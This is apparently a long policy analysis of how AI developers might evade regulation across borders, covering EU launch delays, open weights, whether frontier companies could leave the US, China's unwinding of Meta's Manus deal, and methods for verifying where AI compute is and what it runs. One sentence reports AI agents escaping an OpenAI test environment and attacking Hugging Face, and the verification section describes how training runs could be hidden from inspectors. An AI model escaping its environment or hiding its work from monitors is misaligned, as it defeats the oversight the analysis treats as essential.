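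At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after making changes that satisfied the authority, including clearer privacy information and a check on users' ages.

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek told the same authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. Serving customers from abroad was therefore a poor way to escape European law, because Apple and Google control the stores and have a lot to lose in Italy. People could still reach DeepSeek in other ways.

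Some developers seem to be quietly evading part of the AI Act. When the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, 20 of the training-data summaries the Act requires were missing, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Other companies published summaries too vague to show which models they covered. A missing summary may reflect slowness as much as defiance, but the company faces no penalty until the Commission acts.

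Governments can also give way. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, delayed rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027 at the earliest. Experts have called such changes a "partial retreat", according to the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*. But the delay did little for frontier developers, because the power to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

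When many governments regulate AI at once, Lancieri and colleagues think countries may tolerate each other's different rules, agree on common ones, follow a single powerful regulator, or split into separate markets with separate products. They expect something close to separate markets, with cooperation only where it brings clear economic gains. They think a Brussels effect, in which others follow the EU's rules, is unlikely for AI in the short to medium term. Part of their evidence is that Meta and Apple have held products back from Europe.

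### Launches that Europe missed

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* is the fullest count of such cases, covering 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11 percent of the releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. The figure for Britain was 7 percent. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases in the EU, about 26 percent.

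The EU rarely had to wait for the world's top-ranked model, and Britain never did. An exception was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which was ranked first for part of the 71 days when people in the EU could not use its web app. Software developers in the EU could connect their products to the model from the first day, so Anthropic lost consumer subscriptions but not its business customers.

The table adds some well-known AI products that GovAI's dataset may not include. Several cases come from TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, and the last comes from ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*.

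| Product | First launch | Missing from | Delay and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | March 2023 | EU | Nearly four months, then launched |
| Meta AI chatbot | September 2023 | EU | 18 months, then launched |
| Claude 3 Opus web app | March 2024 | EU | 71 days, then launched |
| Google AI Overviews | May 2024 | EU | Nine months, then launched in eight countries |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | EU | Five months, then launched |
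| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | EU and Britain | Under three months, then launched |
| Meta's Llama 4 | April 2025 | EU | Withheld at launch |
| Apple's Siri AI | September 2026 | EU and China | Withheld, with no date for a launch |

Most of these products reached Europe within a year. Their makers gave up some income and came back once they had changed the product or the regulator had explained what it wanted. Some Europeans did not wait, and Fortune (2025) reported that guides to reaching Sora through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, had spread online. A company that withholds a product therefore may not keep every European out, but it earns less from Europeans than it would from a proper launch.

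GovAI counts 68 cases in which companies delayed or refused releases in the EU and Britain, and tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the biggest cause, especially for models that handle images, sound or video. GovAI inferred the causes from public sources, and companies have an interest in blaming a law for a delay when their product was not ready. According to CEPA, many European policymakers suspected that American companies were slowing launches to make a political point, while the companies said they were being prudent.

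Britain offers a partial test of these explanations, because it kept data protection law very similar to the EU's. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reported that Meta released multimodal Llama models (ones that handle images as well as text) in Britain but not in the EU. GovAI prefers the simpler explanation that EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to say how it applied to language models, though Meta may have been punishing the EU. If GovAI is right, a government can prevent some withdrawals by answering companies' questions faster, without weakening the rule.

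GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act, and Figueiredo (2026) reports that GovAI's researchers warned enforcement might create barriers later. Siri AI may be the first case, but Apple has not given its exact reasons, and an analyst interviewed by ITPro pointed to a dispute over how closed Apple's platform is.

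These cases show that large companies will give up European sales for a while because of rules on personal data and competition. They are weaker evidence about safety rules, since no company in the table clearly gave those as its reason for a delay. Delays had also become less common, and between January and May 2026 none of the four companies held back a publicly released model from the EU or Britain. GovAI suggests that the companies had become better at compliance and had more to gain from selling everywhere.

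US export controls then interrupted releases in Europe, leading Anthropic to pull both its widely available Fable model and Mythos, which it had offered only to selected organisations. GovAI thinks American national security concerns may now hinder European access more than European regulation does. A developer's home government can therefore block a release abroad, even when the developer wants to sell there and the local regulator would allow it.

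### Open weights

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, whereas it can later reverse a decision to withhold a service from Europe. Where it first releases the weights hardly matters, because people in other countries can in practice get them too.

In principle the EU AI Act still applies. It treats a free model as on the market if a company supplies it in the course of business, according to a definition quoted in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but Arab 48 notes that this exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risks, the Act's category for the most capable ones. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents under any licence.

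If evaluators discover after release that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, a developer that runs it on its own servers can switch it off the same day. The Commission could order the developer of an open model to recall it and fine the company for breaking the Act, but neither step would delete the copies people have already downloaded. People who have those copies can also remove the model's safeguards.

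Meta's release of Llama 4 shows that borders do little to contain a downloadable model. The licence gave people and companies based in the EU no right to use the multimodal models directly, although they could use products that others had built with them. Meta could therefore argue that it had not offered the models there. But a licence does not prevent anyone from downloading a model, and its terms will not deter someone who intends to misuse it.

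The Commission tried to address this in guidance from July 2025. If a developer clearly excludes the Union from a model's release and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The regulator can reach the company, but the company may be a twenty-person firm that knows nothing about how the model was trained. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only in some cases, roughly when it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Hardly any company modifying a frontier model would use that much.

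Publishing weights is an expensive way out of a safety agreement for a company that relies on subscriptions, because cloud companies can sell access to the same model without paying for its training. It costs much less for a company that earns its money elsewhere, as Meta does from advertising. Such a company also has reasons to publish that are unrelated to regulation, including free improvements by outside programmers. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, says open developers may gradually adopt more responsible practices to protect their reputations and market access. Developers that don't want European customers would have less reason to do so.

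### Internal use

A developer can avoid most sales rules by not selling the model, since the EU AI Act exempts research and development before release.

The exemption does not cover everything a company does internally. The Act can apply when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use in the Union. One of its recitals also suggests that a model counts as on the market if the company builds it into its own products or services. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to what the company provides to others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether a model that writes most of a company's code is essential to its products. A developer that kept such a model in California could make the simpler argument that it had put nothing into service in Europe.

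Companies can also limit a release to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos and OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 Cyber in 2026. CEPS sees Anthropic's decision as a possible model for responsible behaviour, because defenders get to use a dangerous capability before attackers do. However, a developer that selects only American customers may have no obligations to the Commission under the AI Act. Supplying even one European bank would probably put the model on the Union market.

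A developer can keep a new model private without ruinous losses, even if training it cost billions of dollars, because it can continue selling its previous model. It loses only the extra revenue from the better model and any customers who leave for a rival's newer product. In return, it gets a stronger tool for its own research, perhaps for several months before anyone outside knows what the model can do. Under a pacing agreement in which rivals have also delayed their releases, the developer would lose even less, because few customers would have a better product to switch to.

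However, models can cause harm before they are sold. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped from one of OpenAI's test environments.

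## Whether a whole company can leave

A government that wants to control a model before its release needs power over the company that holds it. The company may warn that it would move its headquarters, staff and future investment elsewhere rather than comply. Developers and their allies have given such warnings since at least 2023, but no large American developer has moved its headquarters abroad.

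### Warnings that rules would drive companies away

In May 2023, while the European Union was drafting the AI Act, Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with it but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. He objected to wording that might have put systems like ChatGPT in the Act's high-risk category. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The next month more than 150 executives, from companies including Airbus, Renault and Siemens, warned in an open letter that the Act could lead innovative companies to move their activities abroad. They wanted a law that stated broad principles and left the details to an expert body.

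The final Act doesn't treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, but it gives their providers binding duties, which is more than the executives wanted. The French and German governments had also pressed for lighter rules, so it is hard to say how much the executives' warnings affected the outcome.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them and take precautions against catastrophic harm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, and asked for federal rules instead. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, replied that moving headquarters would not let a company avoid it, because it covered any company doing business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly, he said, because it singled out the largest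 models whether or not people used them for anything risky. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires much less of developers.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked their plan to turn the company into a more conventional business. OpenAI denied planning to leave. In October the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, allowed the restructuring on conditions and said OpenAI had committed to staying in California. Altman said he had told Bonta that the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued.

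Each time, the companies got part of what they wanted, though never solely because of the warning. They were also talking about leaving a state or a market, which is a much smaller step than leaving the United States. OpenAI could move from San Francisco to Austin without federal approval and keep its chips, banks and most of its investors.

Gilad Abiri's 2025 essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that a country cannot secure a lasting lead in AI by loosening its safety rules. This disputes the usual warning about companies leaving, which is that a country must choose between strict rules that cost it its AI industry and loose rules that let it lead the world. A lead in AI is brief because software spreads quickly, and Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. A country that drops its safety rules therefore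 gives up lasting protection for an advantage of a few months. Its rivals then drop theirs too, leaving every country more exposed to misuse and accidents.

Abiri also claims that clear rules attract investment by reducing uncertainty. That is plausible for banks and hospitals that buy AI, but less so for a developer facing a limit on training. A short lead could also matter a lot if AI speeds up AI research. Abiri argues more persuasively that a government weighing a company's threat to leave should count what it would lose by giving in, including the effect on other governments' rules.

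### Redwood Research's argument

A threat to leave the country works only if the company could carry it out. In *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, argues that a frontier AI company probably couldn't. Its argument has five steps and considers a company that wants to escape the US government's leverage completely.

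1. The company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, because anything it left behind would give the government a hold on it.
2. The president can block the export of chips and freeze assets without asking Congress.
3. The company could not move so much in secret.
4. If it abandoned its American assets and fled, it would lose its place at the frontier.
5. The government would probably use its powers, because a departure would look like a threat to national security.

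If all five steps hold, the company cannot use the threat of relocation to bargain against federal rules. The third step is the easiest to accept, and the others need more qualification. Redwood points out that smugglers often move chips a few thousand at a time, whereas a frontier developer would need to move millions. At 3,000 per shipment, a million chips would take more than 300 shipments, and hundreds of employees would know about them.

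### Chips and model weights

US export law treats carrying a controlled chip out of the country as an export, even if the company still owns it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls, and the president can change which items and destinations require a licence. Redwood cites the controls on exports to Huawei, a Chinese technology company, as a precedent. People who deliberately break the rules can go to prison.

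A president could use this power against a departing developer, but the rules in force in December 2026 would do little to stop such a developer from leaving. The newest is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which the bureau announced on 15 November and filed for public inspection on the 16th. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As an interim final rule, it binds companies now, but the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it.

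The rule is aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. TechCrunch estimates the threshold at roughly the capacity of 750 H100 chips, according to UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*. The Chinese company whose engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives had rented about three times that capacity. A data centre that already serves such customers has 90 days, until 17 February, to obtain a licence to continue.

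A second part requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. The bureau's older country lists still apply, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that exports to the United Arab Emirates need a licence, except for certain approved companies.

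An American developer can therefore still fill a Malaysian data centre with new chips without a licence, and the country requirements do not cover Finland or Canada, so Kazanov's claim that any foreign data centre would need Washington's permission is too broad. But the exemption depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A developer that built in Malaysia and then moved its head office to Singapore would need licences for later shipments. Under the rule, moving compute abroad is easier than moving the whole company to one of those five countries.

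Redwood also says that moving intellectual property out of the country would be illegal, which is doubtful as a general statement about model weights. The same rule formally removed the Biden administration's unenforced export classification for weights, so a developer that copied its weights to London would not automatically break the law. Officials may still be able to restrict particular models, since GovAI found that export controls had led Anthropic to pull two models from Europe in 2026.

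Parts of the new rule may not survive a lawsuit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to treat selling computing capacity as a service outside its export rules. The bureau had also asked Congress for a law giving it this power, the Remote Access Security Act, but Congress has not passed one. The bureau now maintains that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks that claim, because companies had reasonably believed that renting was allowed. These doubts concern foreign data centres serving Chinese companies, so they matter less for Redwood's case, where shipping a chip out of Texas is an export under any interpretation of the rules.

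### Emergency powers over money

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze property or block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood argues that presidents have read this condition broadly, and that a move would almost certainly involve a foreign landlord, bank or supplier. The president could then block the company's payments even if the company took no chips with it.

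The act has already been used to limit American investment in Chinese chips and AI. Using it to stop an American company from moving to Canada would be much harder to justify, because the president would have to identify a foreign threat. He could say that Canada might fail to protect the model from Chinese spies. Judges usually defer to presidents on such matters, but he would have little precedent to rely on.

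The act also bars the president from regulating "information or informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that the exception also covers a file of weights, though no court has settled whether it does.

The Supreme Court has ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs. Redwood considers that ruling largely irrelevant because a freeze is a restriction, not a tax. That is probably right. Oddly, the president may therefore find it easier to ban a company from paying a foreign builder than to charge it a fee for doing so.

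Even a legally weak freeze could stop a company from leaving. A company that could not pay its staff for three months while it waited for a judge would probably give up on moving, whatever the judge decided. In the exit condition, a freeze would greatly increase R, the cost of relocating, and the company might have to bear that cost before learning whether the freeze was legal.

### What a departing company would have to replace

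Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States, according to Redwood, and the largest developers rent from them. A company could move its head office to Paris and keep renting those machines, but it would have left only formally, because the US government could order the cloud providers to cut off its access.

The location of today's chips will matter less in a few years, because new chips will soon outnumber them. Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, but US export rules cover foreign-made chips that depend on American tools or software, and Morrison Foerster confirms that the November rule kept the worldwide scope of those provisions. The US government could also threaten to cut off a factory's supply of American equipment if the factory sold to a company that had fled. A developer can build abroad if Washington tolerates it, but could hardly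 buy frontier chips otherwise.

Money would be just as hard to replace. Any international bank that wants to do business in the United States would have to respect American sanctions, and Redwood notes that this includes essentially every major bank. The company would also lose most of its investors when it needed tens of billions of dollars for new data centres.

The company would also need a country to move to. China could protect it from Washington, but would probably control it more tightly than the American rules did. Canada depends heavily on American trade, and the Gulf states depend on the United States for chips. The European Union is large enough to resist some American pressure and is trying to rely less on American cloud companies, though that will take years. But a developer that moved there because it disliked American safety rules would have to comply with the EU's AI Act.

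The step is weakest on people. Redwood accepts that individuals can leave with their private savings, but thinks they would not remember enough to compete with American companies. That may be true if a few hundred researchers left suddenly. But Mistral, whose founders came from Meta and Google DeepMind, buys American chips and hires from American developers, and the US government has shown no sign of objecting. If staff left gradually for such a company, there would be no single event for the president to block.

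### Whether a president would stop it

Redwood compares the departure of a frontier developer to Lockheed Martin, a major American arms maker, announcing a move to Canada. It expects weeks of headlines and strong pressure on the president to act. Officials of both parties have treated AI as a national security issue, and the government bought about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. The United States might also put pressure on a host country, even a friendly one, since it has pushed allies to enforce its chip controls against China and used sanctions to make European companies comply with its Iran policy.

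The United States allows some chip sales to China, its main rival, so it might seem unlikely to stop a company from moving to an ally. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences to sell certain chips to China, and committed it to considering each application separately. One condition, published in the Federal Register (2026), caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at half of what its maker ships to American users.

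Redwood answers that chip sales earn money for American companies and keep foreign customers dependent on them, whereas a departing developer would take its profits elsewhere. The government can also tighten exports later but would struggle to bring a company back. Both points are sound, but the January policy shows that commercial arguments can override security concerns in this administration, and a developer planning a slow, partial move could make some of its own.

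The government is also divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the bureau issued it. WilmerHale interprets this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule. A company trying to leave might find support in one department even if another wanted to stop it.

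On 20 November Trump told reporters that companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built data centres in other countries. He added that he had not yet told his staff, WFTV reported in *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reported that he did not explain how the tax would work, which companies would pay it or when it would start. He also said that his administration would not let a proposed data centre in Finland proceed. He may have meant one of Google's.

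Trump's statement changed no law. A new tax needs an act of Congress, and after the tariff ruling he could not easily create one under his emergency powers. He also contradicted himself, saying both that companies could not build abroad and that they could if they paid. The threat may still make a board hesitate before approving a foreign site. It is also fairly good evidence for Redwood's claim about political will, because a president who objects to a building in Finland would presumably object more to losing a whole company.

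Public opinion is less clear. About three-quarters of voters in the November elections opposed a new data centre in their community, according to WFTV, so many Americans might welcome data centres leaving. Redwood cites public support for a different policy, restricting exports of powerful models. A president could let some data centres leave and still block the company that used them from leaving.

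| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on an American developer that wants to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for chips going to five countries | In force since 19 November | None while its ultimate parent is American; licences needed once it is not |
| Export classification for model weights | Removed on 19 November | No general licence requirement for sending weights abroad |
| Freeze on assets or payments | Power exists, but no order against a developer for trying to leave | Could stop a move within days, with some legal doubt |
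| Tax on foreign data centres | A statement by the president | None |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House but not law | Aimed at foreign adversaries, so little direct effect |

### Manus and the reach of Beijing

China has already partly blocked one company's departure. Butterfly Effect, a start-up founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, makes Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports. The company moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). On 29 December, Manus announced that it was joining Meta in a deal worth more than $2 billion.

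The sale of Manus appeared to take place entirely outside China. Chambers' *Offshore shell, onshore roots* notes that the buyer was a Delaware company and the other party was in Singapore. Ten days later, China's commerce ministry announced that it would assess the deal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. The Financial Times reported in March that China had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country during the review.

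On 27 April China's main planning agency prohibited Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus and ordered the parties to withdraw. Its statement was one line long and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes this as the first publicly confirmed case in which China used its security review of foreign investment to undo a cross-border AI deal.

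Meta complied. By June it had cut Manus off from its data and told its own staff to stop using the tool, while Manus's founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had produced since the sale. It was independent again by September. In October its parent raised more than $500 million from investors including Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and Tencent, according to the Brazilian report *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (Exame, 2026).

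Beijing did not prevent the company from moving to Singapore, but it intervened when Meta, an American company, bought it. The intervention succeeded because the people and companies involved still had something to lose in China. The Chinese authorities could still reach the founders, and Meta earned about $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024, though nobody outside Meta knows how much that influenced its decision.

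The Manus case lends some support to Redwood's argument, though the comparison is rough. Manus should have been much easier to move than OpenAI, because it had few chips of its own and relied on other companies' models. If Manus could not complete its exit, a frontier developer with millions of chips should find it harder. But Chinese officials can stop a founder at the airport without persuading an independent judge, while an American president would have to defend a similar order in court.

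The order also came four months after the sale, when Meta had already begun to integrate the product. The parties could return money and delete files, but Meta's engineers would still remember what they had seen. A government that acts after a developer's know-how has left can therefore reverse the sale more easily than it can recover the knowledge.

### Keeping a company is not the same as making it safe

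Beijing unwound the Manus sale to keep technology in the country, and an American president would probably block a company's departure for the same reason. Neither decision need depend on how carefully the company tests its models. If Congress has not limited the pace of training, a developer that cannot leave Texas can still train there as fast as it likes and ignore the White House Accord without penalty.

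The government can also use its power over a company to make it less cautious. When Anthropic refused in 2026 to drop its limits on military uses of its models, the Pentagon threatened to cut it off from defence contracts, a dispute that Redwood itself mentions. A company that cannot leave is easier to govern, whether the government wants it to go slower or faster, so a careful developer that could credibly leave might resist such pressure better.

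A threat to leave can also succeed without being credible. An administration that already dislikes a safety rule may welcome the threat as an excuse to drop it. Companies that cannot leave have more reason to try to change the rules from within, which Hirschman called "voice". He expected owners of capital in large countries to turn to it, and wealthy companies have a lot of influence when they do. In 2025 investors and executives including OpenAI's Greg Brockman put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI.

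If a US president let a developer such as OpenAI move to a country with no rules, Britain and the European Union could not stop it. They could only set conditions for selling its models to their residents. An agreement that relies on the United States to keep developers from leaving therefore depends on who is president.

Chinese developers are already outside the United States, so they have no need to leave. American controls limit the chips they can buy or rent, which may slow them down. But the November rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, so it gives Chinese developers no reason to hire better safety evaluators, since doing so would not exempt them. A pacing agreement needs to offer foreign companies a benefit for holding back and withdraw it if they stop.

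### What the new Congress could change

Democrats will have large majorities in both houses when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Congress could settle the doubts about the November rule by passing the Remote Access Security Act, although members would have to reintroduce it because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. It could also order the Commerce Department to restore a control on exporting model weights, or enact Trump's tax. The tax might appeal to some Democrats who want to protect American jobs, but much less to those who promised voters fewer data centres at home.

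The US government could also write a safety law that a company cannot escape by changing its legal seat. After several American companies moved their headquarters to places like Bermuda on paper, Congress passed a law in 2004 that generally treats the new foreign parent as American for tax purposes if the old owners hold at least 80 percent of it and the group does little real business in its new country. A pacing law could likewise treat a developer as American for as long as its former owners controlled it. The government would still need people or assets within reach to enforce that law, and Redwood's argument would be useful to a safety agreement on this point.

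Any of these laws would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Committees can still demand documents and call executives and officials to testify without his approval. Morrison Foerster reports predictions of intense congressional scrutiny of how the administration handles chips that might end up in China. Members could use the same hearings to ask a developer what it plans to do abroad and whether any safety rule influenced those plans.

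## Checking compliance across borders

A law that treats a developer as American wherever it operates is of little use if nobody knows what the developer is doing in, for example, Malaysia. A limit on training can survive a move abroad only if someone establishes where the company's compute is, what it is running, and whether the company took the safety steps it promised. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 ways to govern AI through its hardware, and the table mostly follows those ratings for the methods that deal with chips.

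| Question | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the compute? | Register of chips and their owners | Needs setting up, but no new science |
| Where is the compute? | Location check by timing a chip's replies | Software versions feasible soon; tamper-resistant versions need research |
| Where is it, and what is it running? | Inspection of data centres | Possible now, with access |
| What is it running? | Cloud providers' customer records | Exist now |
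| What is it running? | Partial re-running of declared training | Needs research |
| Did the company take its safety steps? | Embedded evaluators | Began in 2026, apparently with limited access |
| All three | Whistleblower reports | Exist now, with uneven legal protection |

### Where the chips are

A chip register would give every advanced AI chip a number and record its owner and location from the factory to the scrapyard. This is practical because so few companies make the chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the chips' finest features, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

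An owner could lie about where a registered chip is, so inspectors also need a way to check. In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

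A chip's owner can delay its reply to a location check but cannot speed it up, so a chip in Malaysia cannot pass for one in Texas unless somebody extracts its key. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider protecting that key the main security problem. Until chips are secure enough, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that they stay there. Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could start immediately if governments and companies let the inspectors in.

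A chip's location does not show who is using it. For example, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives and rented chips that, as far as anyone knows, were where their owner said they were.

### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever enough compute exists to break an agreement, someone must have it under control. This gives inspectors three tasks:

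- Prevent uncontrolled acquisition, by following every new chip from the factory to a monitored site.
- Detect hidden capacity, by finding existing chips that nobody has declared.
- Prevent escape, by stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules. A developer can "escape" in this sense without moving anything.

They are fairly confident about tracking new chips, because governments could halt production at a handful of factories if tracking failed. They are also confident about monitored sites, because an inspector who can't tell what the chips are doing could, as a last resort, have the power cut. But they assess only technical feasibility, and an American inspector could not shut down a site in Malaysia unless Malaysia agreed.

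Finding hidden capacity is the hardest task. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Many of these may belong to small companies that nobody has looked into, so they aren't necessarily in secret data centres.

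The enforcement breaking point is the amount of compute below which a policy no longer works. For satellite surveillance, it is about 10,000 H100s, which draw roughly 10 megawatts. A site of that size needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building, while a much smaller site looks like any other commercial property. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This is only one study, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

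As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to train an equally dangerous model. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁷ operations, the limit in two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. About 290,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would reach that limit in 100 days. Suppose also that the compute needed to train an equally capable model halves every eight months, roughly the historical rate that Epoch AI researchers estimated for language models in 2024. The table shows how soon smaller sites could train an equally capable model in 100 days.

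| Site size in H100s | Power | Appearance from outside | Years until the site is large enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant, difficult to conceal | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or big chillers on a fairly small building | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 7.7 |

Satellites would therefore stop being reliable after a little over three years, or almost six if the requirement halved only every 14 months. Newer chips would make this happen sooner because they do more work per watt, so the same compute would need less cooling. A developer willing to train for longer than 100 days could also use fewer chips. The strictest proposal in the comparison bans training above 10²⁴ operations, which about 290 H100s could reach in 100 days, so satellites could not be used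 to enforce it even today.

The breaking point matters much more for a long ban than for a short delay, because the compute needed would fall by less than a quarter during a 90-day wait. If the register worked, inspections would also get easier over time, because no new chips could join the hidden ones, which would gradually wear out.

A developer might spread a training run over several sites, each too small to notice. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so they would track chips rather than search for secret buildings. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than frontier models, and nobody knows whether the technique will scale to match them.

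### What the chips are doing

The easiest records to check are those of cloud providers, which already track how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, for billing. If Anthropic declared one training run and Amazon's invoices showed enough compute for three, a regulator could ask what the rest was used for. Software can also distinguish training from other work by its pattern of power use and network traffic. Ansari cites tests in which it identified the work correctly 95 percent of the time, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work.

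Partial re-running is more precise. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals during training and declares the code and data it used between them. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training on trusted chips and checks whether the results match the saved copies. If 5 percent of the intervals were falsely declared, checking 60 intervals would expose at least one false declaration about 95 percent of the time.

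The results will not match exactly because small rounding differences between chips add up, so inspectors must decide how much difference to tolerate. They must also check that the developer did not invent its records to pass the test. One defence is to require a random order for the training data, which makes records much harder to fake convincingly. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that this does not work when a model generates its own training data as it learns. Some reinforcement learning works this way, and it is an important part of how developers now train models.

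Re-running a declared run doesn't show whether a site also made undeclared ones. To rule those out, inspectors would have to compare all the work the site declared with the total its chips could have done, estimated from their power use. Over 100 days, a site with 100,000 chips has 240 million chip-hours available. If the estimate could be off by 10 percent, inspectors could miss 24 million chip-hours, equivalent to 10,000 chips running secretly the whole time, which is as much as a satellite can miss.

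Internal use is even harder to check. Amodei has proposed a wait before a new model helps to build its successor. To enforce it, inspectors would need to know what the model was working on as well as how long it ran. They could re-run a random sample of the requests that staff sent it, but a few copies writing research code would be easy to overlook among the many that a developer runs for testing.

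### Whether the company took its safety steps

An embedded evaluator of the kind Amodei proposed could deal with much of this by reading the requests and asking the staff about them. The evaluator could also see whether a safety test took place before training continued and whether managers ignored the result, which power meters and chip registers can't show.

Embedded evaluators can also keep track of a company that moves its compute abroad. A rule tied to location no longer applies once the compute leaves the country, but a developer in San Francisco probably directs its foreign training runs from the same internal systems as its domestic ones. An evaluator with full access to those systems could monitor a run in Malaysia without travelling there. The company could avoid this by giving the work to a foreign subsidiary with separate systems, so the agreement should cover subsidiaries too.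 If the company shut the evaluator out, the other signatories would at least know that something had changed.

Evaluators also need to know that the model they test is the one the company uses. Some chips have a security feature called confidential computing, which lets evaluators run an agreed test without seeing the model's weights or showing the company the questions. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. The method can prove which model passed the test, but not whether the test was any good.

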